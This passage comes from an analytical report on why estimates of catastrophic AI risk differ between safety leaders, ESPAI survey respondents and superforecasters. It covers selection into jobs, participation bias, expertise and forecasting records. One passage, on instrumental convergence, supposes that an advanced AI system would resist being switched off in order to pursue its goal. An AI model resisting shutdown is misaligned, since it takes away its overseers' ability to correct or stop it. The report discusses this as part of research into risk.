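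- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no stated deadline.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because their deadlines and conditions differ so much, and people with alarming estimates are probably more likely to make the news. The estimates can also refer to different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that insiders often give their "p(doom)", or probability of doom, but that some use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

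### Comparing 25% with 5%

The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 25% among safety leaders at the summit and 5% in ESPAI. This doesn't necessarily mean that safety leaders consider catastrophe five times as likely as other AI researchers do, because even the closest ESPAI question, the hundred-year version, differs from the summit's in several ways.

| | ESPAI, hundred-year version | Summit attendees |
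|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | February 2026 |
| Cause of the catastrophe | Future AI advances | Any |
| Deadline | Within 100 years | Before 2100 |
| People invited | Authors at six venues | Guests chosen for an event |
| Answers | 655 | 59 |
| Median | 5% | 25% |
| Mean | 14.4% | 34.1% |
| Share answering 10% or more | 41% | At least 75% |

The summit attendees' median is five times ESPAI's, but their mean is only about 2.4 times as high. The difference is large by every measure in the table, though the ratio depends on which measure is used.

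The deadlines can't explain the gap, because the summit's question covered about 74 years and ESPAI's covered 100. The shorter period alone should have made the attendees' estimates slightly lower.

The wording of the summit's question probably raised the attendees' estimates, because it included every cause of extinction or disempowerment. One attendee said that most of their estimate came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was two-fifths of their median for extinction from any cause. If AI accounted for the same proportion of every attendee's estimate, the attendees' median for AI alone would be 10%. People who work on AI risk presumably attribute a larger part of the total to AI, so the attendees'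 median for AI alone is probably between 10% and 25%.

Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. ESPAI's question covers disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe" to extinction, which may exclude some of the milder futures that attendees included.

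The effect of the dates is harder to judge. AI advanced a great deal between October 2023 and February 2026, so ESPAI's respondents might give higher estimates now. But ESPAI's median for "extremely bad" outcomes was the same in 2023 as in 2016, despite rapid progress in between. A new ESPAI wave with the same questions would help settle this.

Sampling is probably the most important difference. ESPAI invited people who had published machine learning research, regardless of their views on its dangers. The summit's attendees were invited because they worked on threats to humanity, which people are more likely to do if they take such threats seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how high estimates can be in a self-selected group. It reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from ESPAI's general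 one. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, higher than the summit attendees' median. The paper warns against a direct comparison with ESPAI because its survey offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, added the word "unimpeded" to the question and took place more than two years later. Still, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 5% and 50%.

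The gap is also large when the survey questions are worded more similarly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, whose views are common in the safety community. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. In ESPAI's long-run question, which uses the same terms, 38% of respondents gave 10% or more. Half of the forecasters also expected HLMI by 2030, while ESPAI's combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2047. Some of the gap in risk estimates may come from this disagreement about how soon HLMI will arrive and how much time people will have to prepare for it.

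## Selection into jobs and into the sample

Safety researchers may give high risk estimates because people who were already worried took those jobs. This is called job selection, where people choose an employer, or an employer hires them, partly because of what they already believe about AI risk. Beliefs can also influence who answers a survey. If the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, the results are distorted, which is called participation bias.

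Selection into jobs produces a real gap in risk estimates between employers, although the jobs did not cause it. Participation bias affects only the survey's results, and can create a false gap or hide a real one.

### How job selection creates a gap

Suppose that 38% of 1,000 researchers are concerned, meaning that they put the risk at 10% or more, as in ESPAI's long-run question. Suppose also that 10% of the concerned researchers take a job at a safety organisation, compared with 1% of the others, and that nobody changes their mind afterwards.

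| | All researchers | Safety organisations | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 380 | 38 | 342 |
| Others | 620 | 6 | 614 |
| Share concerned | 38% | 86% | 36% |

The result is a gap of 50 percentage points, even though no job influenced anyone's opinion. Almost all of the gap comes from the high share at safety organisations. The share elsewhere barely falls, because few people take safety jobs.

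The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the number of concerned people divided by the number of others. Selection multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two joining rates:

odds at safety organisations = odds among all researchers × (joining rate of the concerned ÷ joining rate of the others).

In the example, the odds of being concerned are 0.61 among all researchers and 6.1 at safety organisations, so 86% of safety staff are concerned. This result depends only on the ratio of the joining rates, so it would be the same if safety jobs were ten times rarer. With a ratio of three, 65% of safety staff would still be concerned.

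In ESPAI's hundred-year question, 41% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with at least 75% of the safety leaders surveyed at an event in 2026. Setting aside the differences between the questions, the same formula implies that selection alone could produce the 75% figure if researchers who would answer 10% or more were a little over four times as likely as others to end up in the second group. This condition would be easy to meet, because the event's organisers left out people who consider the risks too small to work on.

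Selection between industry and universities is probably much weaker, because researchers also weigh pay, computing resources, teaching and the freedom to publish. Most companies in the industry group don't build frontier systems, so a worried researcher has little reason to avoid them. Even a modest preference could still produce a noticeable difference. If 20% of concerned researchers worked in industry, compared with 27% of the others, 31% of industry researchers and 40% of academics would be concerned. ESPAI might not detect this nine-point gap if its sector figures cover only the small sample of respondents whose details the team looked up.

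### Joining, avoiding and leaving frontier companies

Selection into jobs could raise or lower the average risk estimate at frontier companies. Some people who fear a catastrophe may refuse to work there because they don't want to bring it closer, while others may join because they hope to make the systems safer. People who doubt that AI will ever be very powerful may find the work unappealing, and their absence would raise the average.

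These effects can cancel out. Suppose a frontier company has 100 people on safety teams, of whom 86% are concerned, and 900 other researchers, of whom 30% are. Across the whole company, 36% are concerned, the same share as among the researchers outside safety organisations in the first example. A survey that reported one figure for the company would show no gap between it and those researchers, despite strong selection into both parts of the company.

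Departures also change a company's average, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers are concerned, and 20% of them leave, compared with 5% of the others. The concerned share of the company's researchers falls from 40% to 36%, while 73% of the 110 who left are concerned. If they all move to safety organisations where the concerned share is below 73%, they raise the share there, which widens the gap further. People who turn down a job offer out of concern have the same effect as people who leave, but they never appear in the company's records.

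Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Irving already held that view, the average estimate at each company fell slightly when Irving left. Irving may have left for reasons other than concern about AI, and a few well-known cases are not enough to estimate how common such departures are.

Some researchers suspect that selection lowers risk estimates across the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists career selection among the reasons AI researchers might underestimate the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Neither paper measures the size of this possible effect.

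If people who dislike AI never become machine learning researchers, companies and universities both miss out on them, so their absence does not by itself create a gap in risk estimates between the two. Optimism about the field's potential can also accompany a high risk estimate, as it did among ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia.

The best evidence of job selection would be risk estimates that people gave before they chose an employer, along with their reasons for taking, refusing or leaving a job. ESPAI and Field's survey recorded opinions at only one point in people's careers, so neither can show whether the opinion or the job came first. The case for job selection at safety organisations therefore rests mainly on how these organisations recruit and on the fact that a little selection can produce a large gap in risk estimates.

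### How participation bias works

The formula for job selection also works for participation bias, with response rates in place of joining rates. Suppose 40% of a group is concerned about AI risk, and 15% of the concerned people answer a survey, compared with 10% of the others. In a group of 1,000, 60 of the 400 concerned people and 60 of the 600 others would answer, so 50% of respondents would be concerned, compared with 40% of the whole group.

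About 15% of the people contacted for ESPAI took the survey, and 47% of respondents to its general extinction question answered 10% or more. So of every 100 people contacted, about 7 would have answered 10% or more and 8 would have given a lower answer. If nothing is known about the other 85, any number of them might have answered 10% or more, so the share of everyone contacted who would do so could be anywhere from 7% to 92%.

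These limits are called worst-case bounds. The distance between them equals the share of people who did not answer, so inviting more people narrows the range only if the response rate rises. Even with a 60% response rate, the range would run from 28% to 68%.

The non-respondents almost certainly do not all think alike, but the bounds still show how much any narrower conclusion depends on assumptions about their views. Grace (2017) acknowledged in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that, in the survey's first wave, nearly four researchers had not answered for every one who had, and that the non-respondents' views were unknown.

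### How ESPAI tried to prevent it

The main safeguard in ESPAI is a vague invitation, which means people decide whether to take part before they know that some questions are about risk.

An announced topic can attract an unusual group. Before the Harvard talk on AI and extinction, 93% of the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In other surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The groups and dates differ, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

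ESPAI's second safeguard was payment, which gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their views on AI. Grace and colleagues first tested it on two pilot groups, each with 5% of the email addresses they had collected. They offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

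The pilots could also have provided evidence about non-respondents' opinions. People who answer only for the money would not have responded without it, so a difference in risk estimates between the paid and unpaid groups would suggest participation bias. Grace and colleagues report only that the response rates differed. The later offer to the unpaid group would make the comparison harder, unless it used only answers from before that offer.

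The questions themselves seem to have put off few people. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 3,270 opened the survey, and 492 of those left without answering anything, so about 97% of the non-respondents never opened it. The 492 could see at most three pages, and AI Impacts notes that only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 had answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would have fallen only from 47% to 40%.

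About 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that questions about risk do not drive people away. This is reasonable evidence, but someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 has more reason to continue than someone deciding whether to start.

The 2022 wave is more vulnerable to this problem because only 73% of its respondents finished. If unconcerned people were more likely to drop out that year, part of the apparent fall in concern between 2022 and 2023 came from the later survey's higher completion rate rather than changed opinions.

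The invitation was not completely neutral, because it linked to earlier, well-publicised surveys and named some of the organisers and their affiliations. In 2022, Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts and MIRI, and also tried no logo. The response rates for the different logos were all 8–9% before reminders. Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation also varied. The mix of respondents could also have differed despite the similar response rates, because a MIRI logo could attract some worried people and put off an equal number of sceptics.

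### Who answered

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of respondents and non-respondents (369 and 589 people). The largest difference was in whether people worked in industry or academia. In the journal version, they reported that people who worked in industry were "61% as common among respondents as non-respondents". In the preprint, they described the 61% as industry researchers' likelihood of responding relative to the base rate, which is a slightly different quantity.

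The journal's figure makes it possible to estimate the response rate in industry. Let *x* be the share of non-respondents who work in industry. Of every 100 people contacted, 85 did not answer, including 85*x* from industry, and 15 did, including 15 × 0.61*x* from industry. The industry response rate is therefore

9.15*x* ÷ (9.15*x* + 85*x*) ≈ 9.7%,

whatever the value of *x*. The academic rate does depend on the size of the industry group. If a quarter of the respondents worked in industry and the rest in academia, about 18% of academics responded, or 1.9 times the industry rate. If only a tenth worked in industry, the ratio was about 1.6. People discussing the survey have put the difference at about 1.5-fold, which is slightly too low on the journal's figures. The direction is clear: academics were more likely to respond.

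*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often they are cited. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which appears to draw on the same survey, calls the academic skew a common response bias in surveys of AI talent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* found that respondents to ESPAI's 2016 wave had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had far fewer citations.

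The effect on the results depends on whether the under-represented groups hold different opinions.

| Group, 2023 | Response | Opinions compared with other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61% as common among respondents as non-respondents | Same median on extinction (5%) |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%, compared with 58% overall |
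| Studied in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | Higher median on extinction (10%, not 5%) |

Highly cited researchers responded much less often, but their opinions on this measure were almost the same as everyone else's, so their low response rate makes little difference. People who studied in Asia were only slightly under-represented, but they gave higher extinction estimates. AI Impacts points out that correcting for their under-representation would raise the survey's extinction estimates, the opposite of what most critics suspect.

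A comparison like this can only detect bias related to characteristics the team could look up. It does not show whether academics who were worried about AI were more likely to answer than others of the same age, region and citation count.

### Direct evidence on opinions

Some people respond or decline because of their opinions. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers are probably over-represented, since they tend to know about the survey, and a few wrote to check that colleagues had received an invitation. Thomas Dietterich, by contrast, declined after reading the questions.

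The organisers also tried to learn why people declined. The invitation to the 2024 wave, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, included a link where non-respondents could give their reasons, but only 12 people used it. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thinks such objections could explain at most something like 10% of refusals, and probably fewer.

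An earlier survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), had tried harder to reach non-respondents, with little more success. One invited speaker had replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom worried that people who considered HLMI unlikely were staying away, so they chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and all three expected HLMI sooner than the average respondent in their group. This doesn't support the worry, but three people are too few to settle the matter, and the 25 who still didn't answer may have been the most sceptical.

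Two known forms of participation bias in ESPAI together probably account for less than ten points of the share of respondents who answered 10% or more on the general extinction question. Safety researchers made up at most about a tenth of the 2023 respondents. If all of them answered 10% or more, excluding them would lower the share from 47% to 41%. If, in addition, a tenth of the non-respondents refused because they consider the risk negligible, and the others resemble the remaining respondents, the share among everyone contacted would be about 38%. Both assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

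### How large could the bias be?

In January 2024, a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, argued that a 15% response rate was too low to reveal much about what AI researchers believe. The commenter thought that the many researchers who are not very concerned about AI risk may have ignored the survey, and that they would have answered differently. The commenter added that leading medical journals generally require response rates above 60%, and that a computer science professor had found the results hard to reconcile with conversations among colleagues. The commenter suggested contacting fewer people and paying each of them more. One of the organisers replied that offering $100 the year before had not raised the response rate.

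Another commenter estimated that for response bias to turn a true share of about 20% into the survey's 40%, concerned researchers would have to be roughly three times as likely to respond as others. The commenter found this implausible because the invitation hardly hinted at the subject. Even differences such as seniority or sector changed response rates by a factor of only about 1.5. If opinions about AI risk doubled the response rate, many other attitudes would presumably have equally large effects, and they can't all do so at once. The commenter guessed that the true share might be 30% or 50%.

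The odds formula gives the true share for any assumed ratio of response rates.

| Response rate of the concerned ÷ response rate of the others | True share if the survey shows 40% | True share if the survey shows 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 37% |
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 47% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 57% |

The commenter's argument about the size of the bias is stronger. A ratio of three is hard to explain when 97% of the non-respondents never opened the survey. However, the factor of 1.5 for demographic groups is weak evidence about the effect of opinions, since busy senior researchers and well-paid company staff may ignore surveys on any subject. The critic is right that a low response rate allows substantial bias and that the published checks can't exclude it. Medical journals' rules don't settle the question, because the amount of bias depends on why people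 don't answer as well as how many don't.

Even a small response bias could matter for the median. On the long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If such people were 1.37 times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be half. If they were 1.5 times as likely, the true median would be slightly below 5%.

AI Impacts' best reply is that the median on the extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI, so this is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence that the survey did not miss sceptics, because excluding the most interested respondents does not add the answers of people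 who refused to take part.

### When uneven response creates a false gap

Academics responded more often than industry researchers. The lower response rate in industry makes that sample smaller but does not by itself bias a comparison between the sectors. A false gap appears when researchers' opinions also affect whether they respond, and do so more in one sector than in the other.

Suppose that 40% of researchers are concerned in both sectors, and that the overall response rates are close to those in ESPAI.

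| | Response rate of the concerned | Response rate of the others | Share concerned in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 18% | 18% | 40% |
| Industry, if opinion has no effect on response | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Industry, if the concerned respond more | 12% | 8% | 50% |

In the second row, industry's low response rate doesn't bias the estimate. In the third, the survey shows a ten-point gap that doesn't exist. The same bias could also hide a real gap. If only 31% of industry researchers were concerned, and 12% of them responded compared with 8% of the others, the survey would show 40% concerned, the same as in academia. If concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to respond in both sectors, both figures would be too high, but they would still be equal if the true shares were equal.

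Opinion could have a larger effect on survey responses in industry than in academia. To someone on a company salary, $50 may be a weaker incentive, so the company researchers who do respond may be more interested in the subject. AI Impacts also suspects that people in industry are more likely than academics to recognise its name. If interested people tend to be worried, both effects would raise the share of industry respondents who report concern. But company researchers who are worried about AI may be reluctant to say so, even in an anonymous survey, which would lower that share.

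ESPAI found a median of 5% in both industry and academia, which could reflect equal opinions or a moderate gap hidden by participation bias. Worst-case bounds can't distinguish between these. With response rates of about 10% in industry and 18% in academia, the bounds allow either sector's share of concerned researchers to exceed the other's by more than 80 percentage points.

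## Differences in expertise

Two groups of researchers may disagree about AI risk because one knows more than the other. At least three kinds of expertise are relevant: skill in building machine learning systems, knowledge of the arguments about their dangers, and skill in forecasting. Researchers who know the arguments tend to give higher risk estimates than other researchers. People with a strong forecasting record have given much lower estimates. Experience in machine learning makes little difference or slightly lowers concern.

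The mix of expertise also varies by employer. Researchers at safety organisations know the arguments about AI risk best, while most of the people who build machine learning systems work at companies and universities. Whether expertise supports the safety researchers' higher estimates therefore depends on whether knowing the arguments matters more than experience building the systems.

### Experience in machine learning

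All ESPAI respondents have published machine learning research. Grace and colleagues compared respondents by citations and years in the field to see whether more experienced researchers hold different opinions.

| Group, 2023 | Share giving "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
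| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

The paper concludes that seniority had little effect. That is fair for citations, but concern falls steadily with years in the field. The table understates the contrast between newcomers and veterans because its groups overlap, with someone who has 20 years' experience counted in all three of the last rows. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half the respondents may be in the five-year group. If so, roughly 61% of the newcomers put the risk at 5% or more, compared with 48% of the veterans, though the veterans may be a small group.

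Many machine learning researchers think people's concerns about future AI risks come largely from misunderstandings of AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far this was the case, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". Respondents may have been thinking of the general public, though, rather than safety researchers.

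Field's small survey asked people how well they knew various technical terms. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the other groups with standard machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling variables that depend on each other. But Field took these terms from university courses, and someone can train large models without needing all of them. Among the academics, 44% had never heard of Markov random fields or knew only the name. Safety researchers' slightly lower familiarity with these terms is therefore weak evidence that they misunderstand the systems they worry about.

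### Knowledge of the arguments about risk

The same survey shows that many machine learning researchers don't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety.

| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it or only heard the name: all | Same: academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
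| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals pursuing the same sub-goals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |

Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments about loss of control. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If this is right, an advanced system could resist control even though nobody designed it to.

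Of the experts Field surveyed, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. Field's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

Unfamiliarity with this term probably can't explain a gap between industry and academia. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. If all of them knew the term, about 69% of the other respondents did not, almost the same share as among academics. Industry researchers were therefore probably about as unfamiliar with it as academics.

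Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that an AI researcher is not necessarily an expert on AI safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity.

Field found that people who knew AI safety terms were more concerned about AI risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

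A few safety researchers could account for much of the pattern. About 20 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% who agreed were about three people. The seven safety researchers' average on the switching-off statement was 1.29 out of 5, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven were in the familiar group, three of the other 13 people in it agreed, or 23%. That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

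Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. In 2023, ESPAI respondents read a summary of a related argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a very capable AI system may follow its instructions to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, however, so people can accept an argument about AI risk without giving it priority.

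### Prior thought in ESPAI

ESPAI asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but did not test their knowledge. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little".

As with the gap between regions, a modest difference in answers could produce these medians. Few people choose numbers between 5% and 10%, so a median of 9% suggests that almost half of the people who had thought a lot answered 10% or more. This group made up about 40% of respondents. Since 46.5% of all respondents answered 10% or more, the share among everyone else must have been about 44% or 45%, only about five percentage points lower.

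The 2024 preprint contains two contradictory tables on the long-run question about HLMI. One gives the share of each group that assigned more than 10% probability to an outcome, and the other gives each group's median.

| | Thought little | Thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 621 | 1,113 |
| "Extremely good": share giving more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| "Extremely good": median | 10% | 15% |
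| "Extremely bad": share giving more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| "Extremely bad": median | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes are also impossible in both groups. In one group, a median of 15% requires at least half to have answered 15% or more, but only 41% supposedly answered above 10%. In the other, 68% supposedly answered above 10%, so the median can't be 10%.

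The 71% also conflicts with the result for the whole survey. It would mean that about 790 people who had thought a lot put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, along with about 211 who had thought little. But only about 1,022 of the 2,704 respondents put it at 10% or more. That would leave at most 21 of the remaining 970 or so people, or 2%. Most of them had presumably thought a moderate amount, and it is hard to believe that they were far less worried than both other groups.

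Most likely, someone swapped the 41% and the 71%, and "more than 10%" should be "10% or more". With these changes, all four medians are possible. The total also makes sense, because about 37% of the remaining respondents would have given extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more, which falls between the 34% among people who had thought little and the 41% among those who had thought a lot. Anyone can check this against the published answers. The October 2025 journal version repeats both tables unchanged.

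If the figures were swapped, the gap in concern between people who had thought a lot and those who had thought little would be seven percentage points instead of 37. At about 2.9 standard errors, that gap would still be too large to be plausibly due to chance. People who had thought a lot would also be slightly more likely, not less, to give extremely good outcomes a substantial probability (71% compared with 68%). More thought would then be associated with somewhat higher estimates for both extremes rather than with general pessimism.

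### Should better-informed people count for more?

The argument for trusting the better informed is that people who have studied a question for longer have usually considered more evidence and objections. A researcher who dismisses AI risk because people can always switch a system off may not know why safety researchers expect an advanced system to prevent this. Grace and colleagues accept that thinking more about a topic presumably improves predictions about it.

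But they also warn that people may think more about AI risk because they are already worried about it. Someone who finds the first argument about extinction unconvincing has little reason to read ten more, while someone who is alarmed by it may read them all. The people who know the literature would then be the ones who were sympathetic from the start. Similarly, most people who know a lot about astrology probably believed in it before they studied it, so their knowledge is poor evidence that it works.

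A small effect of this kind could produce the ESPAI result. With the corrected figures, the odds of assigning a probability of at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes are 0.69 among people who had thought a lot (41 to 59) and 0.52 among people who had thought little (34 to 66). If concern raised the odds of having thought a lot rather than a little by about 35%, it would explain the whole gap, even if thinking never changed anyone's mind. With the printed figure of 71% instead of 41%, concern would have had to raise those odds almost fivefold.

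One way to separate the two explanations is to choose at random who learns about the arguments. Field tried this on a small scale by randomly assigning one of four short readings:

- a passage by Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might not do what people want
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
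- a Wired article about AI misuse that mentions neither AGI nor extinction, as a baseline.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. This counts against the idea that a brief explanation is enough to convince sceptics. It is weak evidence about the effect of years of study, though, because the readings took less than five minutes and only about 20 to 30 people received each one.

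People also disagree about which knowledge is relevant. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, based on existing systems and their problems, and a philosophical approach, based on reasoning about how very advanced systems would behave. If future systems fail in much the same ways as today's, the people who build today's systems are the better guides. Their experience is less useful if new dangers appear only once systems become far more capable, and the absence of a catastrophe from current models is then weaker evidence of safety.

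Neither side can show that its expertise is the right kind, so knowing the arguments explains the safety researchers' high estimates only in part, and perhaps not at all. Adjusting for expertise when comparing employers is also risky, because people's earlier opinions may have determined how much they know.

### Forecasters and subject experts

Forecasting skill is easier to measure, because people's predictions can be compared with what later happened. ESPAI respondents were not chosen for this skill, and Grace and colleagues note that subject experts have often forecast poorly.

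The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared subject experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues quote the results with intervals that show the uncertainty due to the small number of participants.

| Group, 2022 | Median | 95% interval |
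|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.1% to 0.75% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and the general existential-risk experts' was more than twelve times as high. There were only 15 general existential-risk experts and a combined 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risk, compared with 88 superforecasters. The AI experts' interval is so wide that it overlaps all the others.

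Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The nuclear and biological risk experts specialise in other dangers, but their median estimate of AI risk was close to the AI experts' and clearly above the superforecasters'. Studying catastrophes may teach people something that applies to AI too, or people who already take catastrophes seriously may choose to study them. The ESPAI result on prior thought is ambiguous in the same way.

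The superforecasters' 0.38% is also not directly comparable with ESPAI's 5%, because the tournament asked only about extinction, while ESPAI's questions include permanent disempowerment.

### Who has forecast AI progress better?

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more.

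| Outcome that occurred | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

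The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in language models helped produce all four, so someone who was right to expect that progress would do well on every question. The outcomes are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and multiplying the ratios as if they were independent, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence.

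On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters because they expected faster progress. They predicted that hydrogen produced with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more. Subject experts may generally expect rapid technological change, which happened in AI but not in these technologies.

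Across the 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Taking the median of people's forecasts made a much larger difference, improving accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Expecting little change therefore helps with many short-term questions but could mislead people about a technology that develops in an unprecedented way.

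Machine learning researchers have also been surprised by AI progress. Between ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 waves, their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 wave, it was 2047.

Forecasters who are worried about AI risk have done well on some questions too. Epoch AI analysed forecasts from 421 people, most of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects outside such tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. These forecasts looked only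 about a year ahead, so they were easier than the tournament's, and the analysis had no comparison group of unworried forecasters. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the technical tests as those who expected it later.

Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, using a scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Superforecasters' median date for AGI, under a definition limited to non-physical work, is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. In the institute's next survey of its expert panel, a few weeks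 later, both groups thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050.

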